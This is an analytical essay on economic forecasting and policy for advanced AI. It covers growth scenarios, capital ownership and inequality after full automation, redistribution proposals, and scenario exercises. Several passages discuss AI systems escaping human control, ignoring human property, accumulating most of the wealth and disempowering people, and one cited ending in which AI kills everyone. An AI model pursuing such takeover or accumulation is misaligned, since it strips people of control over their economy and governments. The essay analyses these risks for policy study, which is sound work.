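On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing with the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

In September, Anthropic described the extreme scenario as likely to require self-improving AI, and by November it was reporting that it expected AI to accelerate its progress dramatically. This doesn't show that Anthropic has AI that can improve itself without people. The company still employs researchers, and METR measured how much AI speeds up the progress that researchers and AI make together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing to mean that its core business plan is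 to achieve recursive self-improvement, and complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Mowshowitz is not a neutral reader, since he thinks fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone, but on his account Anthropic is actively trying to bring about the extreme scenario's main condition.

### The case for leaving catastrophe out

Assuming that humans survive is reasonable if the question is what happens to GDP and jobs by 2030. The Institute's median estimate of the probability of sudden extinction by then is at most 1%, even with rapid progress. Multiplying the extreme scenario's GDP by 0.99 to account for this would hardly change it. By comparison, the extra GDP ranges from 21% to 43% depending on how readily investors are assumed to supply capital, so an economist with limited time should work on the supply of capital first.

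The short horizon also helps, though the scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robots, which might by then be taking over physical work. The paper also says plainly that it isolates a few forces and omits many others.

I find the defence weaker when people use the scenarios to decide what to do. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that scenarios are valuable partly because they allow planning, since "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". Suppose a government could choose between policies that lead to the substantial scenario and policies that lead to the extreme one. The table would show a trade-off between much larger GDP and higher unemployment, and the 9% transfer suggests that the government could fix most of the harm with money. The government would not learn whether one path is more likely to end in disaster. Anthropic says that the model will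 inform its policy proposals, so it intends the scenarios to be used this way.

A 2030 cut-off doesn't solve this problem, because the AI systems of 2030 will still exist after that year. If the extreme scenario raises the risk mainly in the following decade, the model includes the scenario's benefits but leaves out most of its danger.

### Growth sceptics dispute the extreme scenario too

Some economists object that the extreme scenario is far too dramatic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and believe that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, but they don't expect it to raise GDP that quickly.

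They recommend starting with how much richer we expect to be, then working out the growth rate. If income doubles in 15 years, annual growth is only 4.7%. Growth of 16.6% a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The extreme scenario reaches this rate in 2030. The paper measures growth in logarithms, so the same rate appears there as a log change of 15.4%.

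Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking numbers can produce double-digit rates once machines replace workers. But they list five assumptions that must all hold for this to happen in reality:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, rather than on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
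- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The extreme scenario satisfies some of these assumptions by construction, since it has no slump in demand and no cyberattacks. Korinek and colleagues name weak demand as a mechanism they left out. The scenario's boom also doesn't depend on the fifth assumption, because research adds so little in their model. Most of the boom comes from fast adoption and plentiful capital. Moll, who commented on a draft of the paper, also co-wrote the work on which its treatment of capital rests.

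Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose under the extreme scenario, where growth per person would be about 16% if the population grew as slowly as the labour force. Some of Anthropic's reviewers thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought even the modest one understated what the data already show.

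If Moll and Imas are right about growth, that is little reason to expect humans to survive. GDP depends on how quickly millions of firms adopt AI, but a few companies could create the danger from self-improving systems on their own. With d set low, the model could represent a world in which AI companies automate their own research but most other firms are slow to adopt the results. The output would be modest growth, small changes in wages and unemployment of around 4%. On the web page, this would look like one of the safer futures, even though AI companies would already be automating their own research, which is the condition many people fear most.

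## Trammell and Patel on who will own the wealth of an automated world

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive 55% of national income, but the model doesn't cover who they are. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a later time when machines can do all work and nearly all income goes to owners. They argue that almost everything will end up with whoever is richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs, unless governments coordinate to tax capital heavily.

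Their title refers to Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn more on what they save. Wars and spendthrift heirs occasionally reverse this growth. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

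### Why full automation changes the result

Capital and labour have mostly been complements. A third hammer is not much use to a worker with two hands, so as owners pile up machines, each machine earns less and workers earn more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift from labour to capital when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model with a constant σ,

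capital income / labour income = c · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, extra capital shrinks the share of income that goes to its owners. If σ is above 1, the capital share rises toward 100%. The table starts from a capital share of one third and holds technology fixed.

| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
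|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 33% | 33% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.005% | 98% |

Piketty's argument requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40% because technology kept making workers more productive while capital accumulated.

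With full automation, robots can build and run more robots, so a shortage of workers no longer lowers the return on an extra machine. Trammell and Patel use the term loosely, to mean that machines can produce every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People may still work, even for high wages, as in Restrepo's model, but wages shrink toward zero as a share of total income.

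### The inequality figures

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

But people don't hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think few assets are as poorly suited to an automated economy as a cheap house. Shares should do much better, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of the shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the poorer half own 1%. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership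 would be 0.90.

Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at, for example, 0.95 after automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stop widening only if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Suppose one family saves 90% of its income and earns 20% a year, while another saves half and earns 15%. The first family's fortune grows by 18% a year and the second's by 7.5%, so if they started with equal wealth, the first would be more than 100 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Large investors can already buy into private companies that small savers can't, and the share of US corporate capital held by such companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

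The usual ways of catching up also disappear. A poor person can't save out of wages if wages are negligible, and a poor country can't grow quickly by giving its workers better equipment. New entrepreneurs no longer displace old fortunes, because entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Trusts may stop heirs from spending their inheritance.

A Gini coefficient measures inequality only among the living. If the poorer half of Americans died and left their shares to nobody, the coefficient for shares would fall from 0.90 to 0.83. The coefficient also covers only wealth that people own, so it wouldn't change if AI systems took 99% of each person's wealth.

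### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit it would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. They still favour it because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality in both wealth and pre-tax income. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't be enough, since these earn only about 5% of income.

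The tax has to be global because capital can move. When a country raises its rate, investors can invest new money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that a rival country needs about a decade to end up with twice as much capital if returns are 5% a year, but only a year if returns are 100%. Robot factories don't need local workers, so they could be built anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

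Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects on purely economic grounds. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but distinguishes a rise to 70 or 80% from a rise to 100%. The share can reach 100% only if capital keeps accumulating forever, so the return on one more machine must always exceed the return savers require plus the machine's yearly loss in value. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes hardware obsolete sooner. If savers require 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, a new machine must earn more than 33% of its price every year, however many machines there already are.

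The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Machines lose value mainly because new ones do the same work for less money, which also reduces how much a machine has to earn. Suppose falling prices account for 25 of those 30 percentage points. A machine that costs $100 today needs to earn $33 a year, but in ten years an equally capable one costs under $6 and, at the same 33%, needs to earn less than $2 a year.

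Albrecht's claim that people may stop valuing extra output is more plausible. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) explores this possibility. In one example, people get 10(1 − e^(−K)) units of satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and 1 − e^(−L) from L units of services they want a human to perform, such as concerts. They care much more about the goods at first, but tire of them as K grows. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 12% when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. So the labour share could rise toward 100% even if machines can do everything.

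Trammell still expects it to fall toward zero. Beaches will stay scarce, rivals will keep buying military equipment, and some people will always want more capital, for example to extend their lives or to create happy artificial minds. Concerts also take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. He says these arguments vary in rigour, which seems right to me.

Albrecht's objection to the tax applies to the years before wages become negligible. If savers insist on 4% after tax, capital taxed at 50% must earn 8% before tax. Firms then use less capital, and wages fall. In Albrecht's benchmark model, workers would lose in the long run even if the government gave them all the revenue, because wages fall by at least as much as the tax collects. A global agreement wouldn't help, since people can avoid the tax in every country by spending their money instead of investing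 it.

### What the argument takes for granted

Mowshowitz, who appeared earlier as a critic of Anthropic's plans, separates the premises that Trammell and Patel state from those they don't. They say openly that machines replace all labour, that the world is stable enough for fortunes to pass to heirs, that large investors earn high returns and that nobody redistributes much. In *Dos Capital*, he lists the implicit premises:

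- Humanity survives and thrives.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- People control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems far outmatch them.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much of it one person owns.

The tax also needs a working human government that can collect it. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion obviously follows once someone grants all this. Albrecht and Trammell show that this concedes too much, but his main objection is that the difficult questions are about the premises.

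Trammell and Patel never mention extinction or AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In their essay, AI systems advise investors and run companies but own nothing for themselves. Everyone gets the best investment advice they can afford, and Trammell and Patel never ask whether the adviser is working for the client.

Trammell and Patel warn that a ruling elite with a robot army could put down revolts without any popular support, and that nobody should assume democracy will last by default. They also treat private property as a choice that a society makes. If a society doesn't want to spread power widely, they write, it might as well give all capital to the state and share out the income.

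But they think democracy could survive after workers lose their economic importance, because power can also come from being able to destroy things. People could keep enough of this power "to demand a say" in laws and in how society uses its resources. Trammell and Patel mention engineered viruses as an example of how widely AI might spread destructive power, though they hope for something milder.

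Kulveit, in a comment under the essay, finds this unconvincing because biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, he adds, a state would have a strong reason to shrink or confine its population. I think he is right that the threat is a poor foundation for democracy, since a government that fears its citizens might lock them up instead of giving them a vote.

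### Would AI systems respect human property?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a superintelligence would ignore human legal titles. He compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that property ownership has not historically survived changes of this size. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and "property laws as commonly understood in 2025". He considers a loss of control more realistic.

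Thompson also asks why anyone would mind not owning robots if robots met every material need. Robots would keep meeting those needs only if their owners, or the robots themselves, chose to provide for people who have nothing to offer in return.

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, gives the most developed argument for the other side. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says he would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own things, because they would then depend on the property system and be reluctant to damage it. He argues that the other 49 US states don't amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, which is worth something like a trillion dollars, because each state would fear being next and people everywhere would have less reason to work or invest. When the Bolsheviks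 confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, he says, industrial output fell by 80%.

Filan replies that Alaskans do useful work and could fight back. AI systems could agree on a rule that protects every owner who still produces something, which would exclude humans. Assadi answers that AI systems become obsolete too. A system that is useful today will one day live off its savings, like humans, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets productive owners take the property of unproductive ones.

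This gives weaker AI systems a motive to defend human property, but only if they expect to become obsolete. Filan suspects that people could upgrade AI systems more easily than humans, in which case the systems might never have to retire. AI systems might also agree to protect only retired AI systems. Mowshowitz notes that societies have often taken the property of groups that were rich but powerless.

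Even if Assadi is right, Trammell and Patel's conclusion doesn't follow, because AI systems would own part of the wealth. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and their capital grows by 10% a year, while AI-owned capital grows by 20%. After 50 years people own 56% of the total, and after 100 years less than 2%. By then they are nearly 14,000 times as rich as at the start, and nobody has stolen anything from them, but their share is too small for them to decide much.

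In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that humans would keep control by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned the capital at the start. Kulveit draws on this argument in his comment, saying that new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would know about them first, so the human share would fall to roughly zero.

By June 2026 Patel was raising a version of this too. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he suggests that competition will favour the firms or AI systems that most want to grow, and that these could come to dominate the economy without AI killing everyone. Trammell agrees that whoever never tires of accumulating capital will end up with most of the wealth.

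### Is the claim only conditional?

Patel replied to critics that the claim is conditional: if owning capital still means something, inequality explodes. The essay's introduction supports him, since he and Trammell write there that they want "just to explore what follows" from accepting Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth. They also weakened one sentence, which Stratechery quotes as saying that the mechanism that kept inequality in check "will break". The essay now says it "is likely to break".

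A conditional claim can be true even if its premises are unlikely, but Patel went further when he recommended the essay to his readers. His note, which appears on Trammell and Patel's page, says that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality", with the descendants of today's AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". That outcome is probable only if the unstated premises are also probable once full automation arrives. Kulveit puts the chance that they hold at about 1%. If he is right, the chance that those descendants own the galaxies is also at most about 1%.

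Kulveit named the essay as an example of economists' unstated assumptions, which led commenters under *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* to argue about how much authors should disclose. One commenter thought Trammell should have included a disclaimer that he assumed a great solution to alignment and the survival of current laws and markets. The commenter saw no need to list ten assumptions, because most of Kulveit's points came down to these two.

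Kulveit replied that an essay about distribution also has to say whom the AI is aligned *to*. He imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge and lets the foundation reinvest everything it earns. The AI systems do what the philanthropist asked, and nobody breaks the law, but none of the income reaches a living person. The commenter accepted that alignment was more complicated than the disclaimer implied, but pointed out that AI systems could still invest on people's behalf as long as they were aligned enough to hand over the profits.

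Kulveit's foundation is close to something Trammell and Patel predict. They expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and trusts that spend slowly. US foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 30% could do this and still grow by 25% a year. So one disclaimer about alignment and institutions would have been a great improvement, but covering this case would have taken a second sentence saying that living people own the capital and receive its income.

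### Who would collect the tax?

If people keep control of their governments, redistribution could be cheap. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, with the same population, a tax of 1% of output would be enough to pay everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz expects a democracy in this position to redistribute a great deal. He is not very worried about the inequality that would remain, except that wealth can buy power.

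If people lose control, nobody can carry out the advice. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would keep real power once they no longer mattered to the economy or the army. Trammell seems to share part of this doubt. In the June conversation with Patel, he says AI-run political systems will probably tend to outcompete the alternatives once they are much more efficient. Alex Imas, the third participant, says of the models he and Trammell use, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models."

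The prediction about galaxies also creates a problem for taxation. Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy, so a government on Earth that sent a tax demand there would wait at least five million years for a reply.

A government would find the tax easiest to enforce early, while the state still depends on human workers, officials and soldiers. But Albrecht's objection is also strongest then, because most people still live on wages and a tax on capital would lower them. Later, the tax would do little harm to wages, but the owners of the machines might be strong enough to refuse to pay.

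In June, Trammell suggested a way around part of this. The government could raise money with a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and use it to buy everyone shares in companies. People would then own some of the machines before their wages disappeared. Imas likes the idea of giving people capital because those who live on government payments depend on whoever is in power. But shareholders also depend on those in power to make companies pay their dividends.

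## Google DeepMind's comparison of eleven economic policies for AGI

In June 2026 Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the models he and Trammell use contain no political economy. A month later Imas and Julian Jacobs, a DeepMind economist, wrote an essay that does consider politics, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026). It evaluates eleven policies that societies could use to manage economic disruption from AI, using four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility.

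Google DeepMind's comparison rightly separates agency from welfare. A payment that keeps people comfortable but dependent on a ministry or a company could score well on welfare and badly on agency. Sytsma's comparison of Tool World and Agent World can't make this distinction, because it measures welfare by total output. A planner who rates policies on agency assumes that policy can raise or lower q, the probability that living people still own, decide and govern.

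The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which presents its pieces as conversation starters rather than Google's official view. The Institute launched in September under Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google. In their launch essay, they name "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a concern, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Of the four criteria for economic policy, that concern fits most naturally under durability.

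### Which futures a durability test needs

A durable policy works in many different futures, so the result of the test depends on which futures the planner includes. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper with the same title as the essay, uses an "automated, multi-agent" method to test twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies. Its scenarios range from "mild frictional shocks" to a "theoretical post-labour asymptote", the limit at which the economy no longer needs human work. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them.

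This range measures how much work is left for people. Two countries at the far end, with no human jobs left, could treat their people completely differently. One could have an elected government that taxes the machines and pays everyone, while the other could have a government that no longer needs workers or soldiers and stops paying them. A planner who looks only at job losses can't tell these countries apart.

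In this example with invented scores, a planner rates two policies from 0 to 10 in each of three futures. The first is a negative income tax, and the second gives every citizen shares in companies.

| Future | Negative income tax | Shares for every citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Some jobs disappear | 8 | 5 |
| No jobs, and the state keeps paying | 8 | 7 |
| No jobs, and the state stops paying | 0 | 4 |

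In decision theory, a policy's regret in a future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With only the first two futures, the tax has no regret and the shares have a regret of up to 3, so the planner picks the tax. Adding the third future raises the tax's largest regret to 4, so the planner picks the shares. I gave the shares a 4 in that future because a government can end a payment in one budget, but has to seize property or stop enforcing property rights to take away dividends.

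Adding human extinction as a fourth future would change nothing, because both policies would score 0 in it and neither would have any regret. When the choice is only between ways of sharing money, leaving out extinction is harmless unless one of the policies makes it more or less likely, but leaving out disempowerment can reverse the ranking.

Other planners use a similar method with fewer futures. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's gains, brought 46 people from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how the group mapped two very different scenarios and worked backward to find actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. Such a list is useful, but it is robust only to the two futures the organisers chose.

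The RAND Corporation has gone further by studying the economy and the control of AI together. Sytsma had earlier assumed that AI safety was solved, but *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption from AGI in which participants considered how people would need to prepare for a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Such games can't produce a growth rate, but they can make players decide who would send out unemployment benefits while engineers try to regain control of AI.

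### Who pays, and who would keep paying

Any of these transfers needs a payer who is able and willing to keep paying. Suppose a country has 100 workers and a negative income tax with this rule:

payment = $20,000 − 0.5 × earnings

If the result is negative, the worker owes tax. Before AGI, each worker earns $60,000 and pays $10,000, so the scheme brings in $1 million a year. After AGI, wages fall to $10,000. Each worker now receives $15,000, and the scheme costs $1.5 million. If the owners of capital earn $19 million, a tax of about 8% on that income covers the cost.

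The law hasn't changed, but workers have gone from funding the scheme to getting 60% of their income from it. The owners can easily afford the tax, but the government still has to collect it from them every year, and the workers no longer contribute anything they could threaten to withhold.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the traditional tax base to erode as AI reduces labour's share of income. To find a replacement, they separate the normal return on capital, which is the minimum an investor requires, from rents, which are any return above that. A tax on rents doesn't discourage investment. If an investor in a data centre requires 8% a year and earns 20%, the government can take half of the extra 12 percentage points and leave the investor with 14%. A 70% tax on the whole return would leave 6%, so the investor wouldn't build the data centre. Investors could still avoid a well-designed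 national tax by moving abroad, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global one.

A public wealth fund holds assets for everyone and pays out the returns, so it doesn't need a new tax each year. It does need to be very large:

size of fund = yearly payment × number of people / rate of return

Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 trillion a year. Covering that from investment returns would take a fund of $68 trillion at a 5% return, or $17 trillion at the 20% return that might be possible in an automated economy. A fund that started with $1 trillion and reinvested a 20% return would need almost 16 years to reach $17 trillion, and people would need another source of income in the meantime.

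An article by the research group Epoch AI gives a good reason to think that payments could continue even if the recipients had nothing to offer in return. Developed countries already make large transfers to people whose labour the market doesn't value highly, including disabled people and especially the elderly. A rich person who stops paying taxes can be punished by a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and those taxpayers keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. So wealthy owners could go on supporting everyone else indefinitely.

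But if enough owners expect the others to stop paying, the legal system loses its funding and nobody can force anyone to pay. Epoch AI concedes that one might hope for a stronger guarantee than "a carefully constructed game among the wealthy".

The elderly are also an encouraging example partly because they vote, and because the workers who support them expect to grow old too. The owners of an automated economy would have little reason to expect to need a basic income one day. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes work as most people's "primary bargaining chip", and a basic income doesn't give them a new one. A state that no longer depends on its people may have other reasons to look after them, but a planner shouldn't assume that it will.

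### OpenAI's plan to share the gains

OpenAI's proposals from April 2026 cover both how to share money and what to do if control of AI fails. They are titled "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In the 13-page document, OpenAI suggests safety nets that switch on automatically, dividends for citizens and playbooks for containing rogue AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the document as a starting point and not a prescription.

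Under OpenAI's proposal, AI companies would provide the first money for a public wealth fund, which would later invest in long-term assets and pay dividends to Americans (Quartz, *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*). OpenAI also suggests that the government rely more on taxing capital, through higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income, or on "sustained AI-driven returns" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The last option is closest to the tax on rents that Korinek and Lockwood favour.

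This plan gets mixed results on the five questions from the start of the report. People are alive to receive the dividends, but a company that asks for containment playbooks must think it might lose control of an AI system. Private companies still own most of the machines, and the public owns some through the fund. The US government enforces the arrangement, so the dividends depend on it staying willing to pay and stronger than the companies it taxes. The playbooks might lower the odds of disaster, and the dividends could raise or lower them.

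From this point of view, the automatic safety nets are the best-designed part of the plan, because voters can set the terms now, while they still have influence, and the payments will begin without a new political fight. A later government could still repeal the safety nets, but it would have to do so openly.

The fund would also cover only Americans. According to Fortune (2026), it would give all US citizens a stake in AI's growth. If American companies' AI replaced a Kenyan accountant, she would lose her wages, receive nothing from the fund, and be unable to vote for the government that runs it.

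### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic proposes different measures for different levels of disruption. In a milder scenario, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government will need new tax revenue and new ways of sharing it, possibly including a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shares in companies. Anthropic says it is less certain about what to do in this second scenario.

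Each tier of Anthropic's framework is meant to give people time to judge whether they need the next one. The framework leaves what to do "if the link between work and income breaks" to the highest tier. This makes sense for a government that doesn't want to build a basic income system for a crisis that may never come. But by the time that tier is needed, the owners of AI may be strong enough to refuse a heavy tax, so a government would do better to settle the tax early and wait to spend the money.

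### Korinek's list and the economists' letter

Economists were setting out the policy problems of AGI before these companies published their plans. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), Korinek takes the arrival of AGI as given and lists eight challenges:

1. How income is divided
2. Education and skills
3. Keeping society and politics stable
4. Monetary and fiscal policy
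5. Competition between firms
6. Intellectual property
7. Environmental effects of AI
8. International governance of AI

None of the eight headings is about human survival, although the last could cover it. Korinek introduces the last challenge in terms of geopolitics and differences in AI capabilities between countries. He also says that a successful response will probably require meeting many challenges beyond these eight.

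The same paper shows that economists once had to treat survival as an outcome. Korinek describes the world before the Industrial Revolution as one in which land was scarce and people multiplied until a worker added only enough output to keep one person alive. Any further growth in population led to hunger and death. From a purely economic perspective, he writes, "the marginal human was dispensable". In the industrial age, workers became the scarce input and their wages rose about twentyfold. His equation for an economy with AGI is

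Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where L is human labour, K is ordinary capital, M is machines that can do anything a worker can, and A is the level of technology. Output depends only on the sum L + M, so, as in Restrepo's model, the economy can do without workers. The marginal human is dispensable again.

In July 2026 Korinek organised an open letter on AI and the economy with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories. More than 200 people had signed when the letter came out, and Axios reported within days that the number was approaching 2,000. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right.

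The letter, a few sentences long, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. The signatories call for work on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. They also want institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

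The letter doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. I don't think this is a serious fault, because the letter is short, gives job displacement as one example of a risk, and makes no forecast that depends on human survival. Fewer people might also have signed a letter with a longer list of dangers. The signatories don't take human influence for granted, since they say that people still have to build the institutions needed to steer AI. But they call on economists to study this transformation, and an economist who read only the letter could easily conclude that jobs are the main thing at stake.

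### Is sharing the gains a separate job from safety?

Economists could reply that safety is a job for other researchers, since a finance ministry can design a basic income but can't make an AI system trustworthy. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar division, treating public safety, the economy and the balance of power between state and society as separate policy areas. Under safety, Amodei wants testing and audits for the most advanced models, and a government that can block their release as it would ground an unsafe aircraft. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a separate framework for job losses.

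The DeepMind Institute also covers economic policy and AI safety in separate pieces. An essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan is about reading an AI system's reasoning to catch scheming and deception, and a piece by Hassabis is about testing advanced models. Readers of the whole site therefore learn about dangers that an essay on economic policy doesn't have to solve.

Transfers might help people keep their influence. Someone with a secure income can join a campaign, pay a lawyer or subscribe to a newspaper without worrying about the rent. People who own shares in the companies that build AI may also have votes in them. If a transfer makes disempowerment less likely, a planner who rates it only on welfare will undervalue it.

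The separation works less well for policies that affect both jobs and safety. Anthropic says that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, policymakers may need to consider the pace of its rollout, for example by encouraging firms to displace workers gradually. Like Chen's proposals for slowing AI down, this could also make a loss of control less likely. A team that counts only the effect on jobs and a team that counts only the effect on safety may each decide that the delay isn't worthwhile, even though the two benefits together would justify it.

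A wealth fund creates the opposite problem, because it gives voters a reason to oppose a slowdown. Suppose the $17 trillion fund holds mostly AI companies, and new safety rules reduce its return from 20% to 15%. Every American's yearly payment falls from $10,000 to $7,500. People who live on that money may vote against the rules even if they worry about the risk. Investing the fund in other assets would weaken this incentive, but in a fully automated economy few assets would have returns that didn't depend on AI.

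## Two scenario exercises: five European futures and AI 2027

In 2025, two groups published detailed stories about the future of AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote ten endings for policymakers, and humanity doesn't die out in any of them. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, wrote two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's story, advised the Centre on its scenarios. The Centre therefore probably knew about the story's extinction ending and chose not to write one of its own.

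### Nine yes-or-no questions

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, arrange the Centre's five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control its development. The team began with 25 factors that could change an important policy decision and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. The Centre for Future Generations turned each of these into a question with a yes or no answer:

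- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks on their own?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too capable for people to check?
- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a very large AI model?
- Are the US and China in a state-backed race?
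- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits?

Nine such questions have 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, which removed 128. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and, with advice from 20 outside experts, reworked them into five scenarios with two endings each.

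The team didn't choose scenarios for plausibility alone, so one AI takeover in ten endings doesn't imply a 10% chance of a takeover. For example, it left out the case where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

None of the nine questions is about whether people are alive or still govern. The alignment question comes closest, and the team included it because misaligned advanced AI would be "an existentially dangerous event". But whether people survive that event depends on how the team chose to tell the story.

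The team decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility. In the slowest scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but at that time METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Without probabilities, a planner who gives all five scenarios equal attention still devotes a fifth of it to one that has not happened on schedule.

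### Who is in charge at the end

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains the full stories.

| Scenario and ending | What happens | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | A huge training run disappoints, and AI becomes an ordinary tool | People |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Criminals use a free model for mass hacking | Governments, with new policing powers |
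| Big AI: The agent economy | AI agents do office work under human guidance | People, with much power in large companies |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | US companies suspend services in Europe in a fight over regulation | Governments, some of them dependent on five companies |
| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Researchers make great progress on alignment, and a treaty licenses and taxes AI | The governments that signed |
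| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Alignment lags while the US and China run their best AI in secret projects | The US and Chinese governments |
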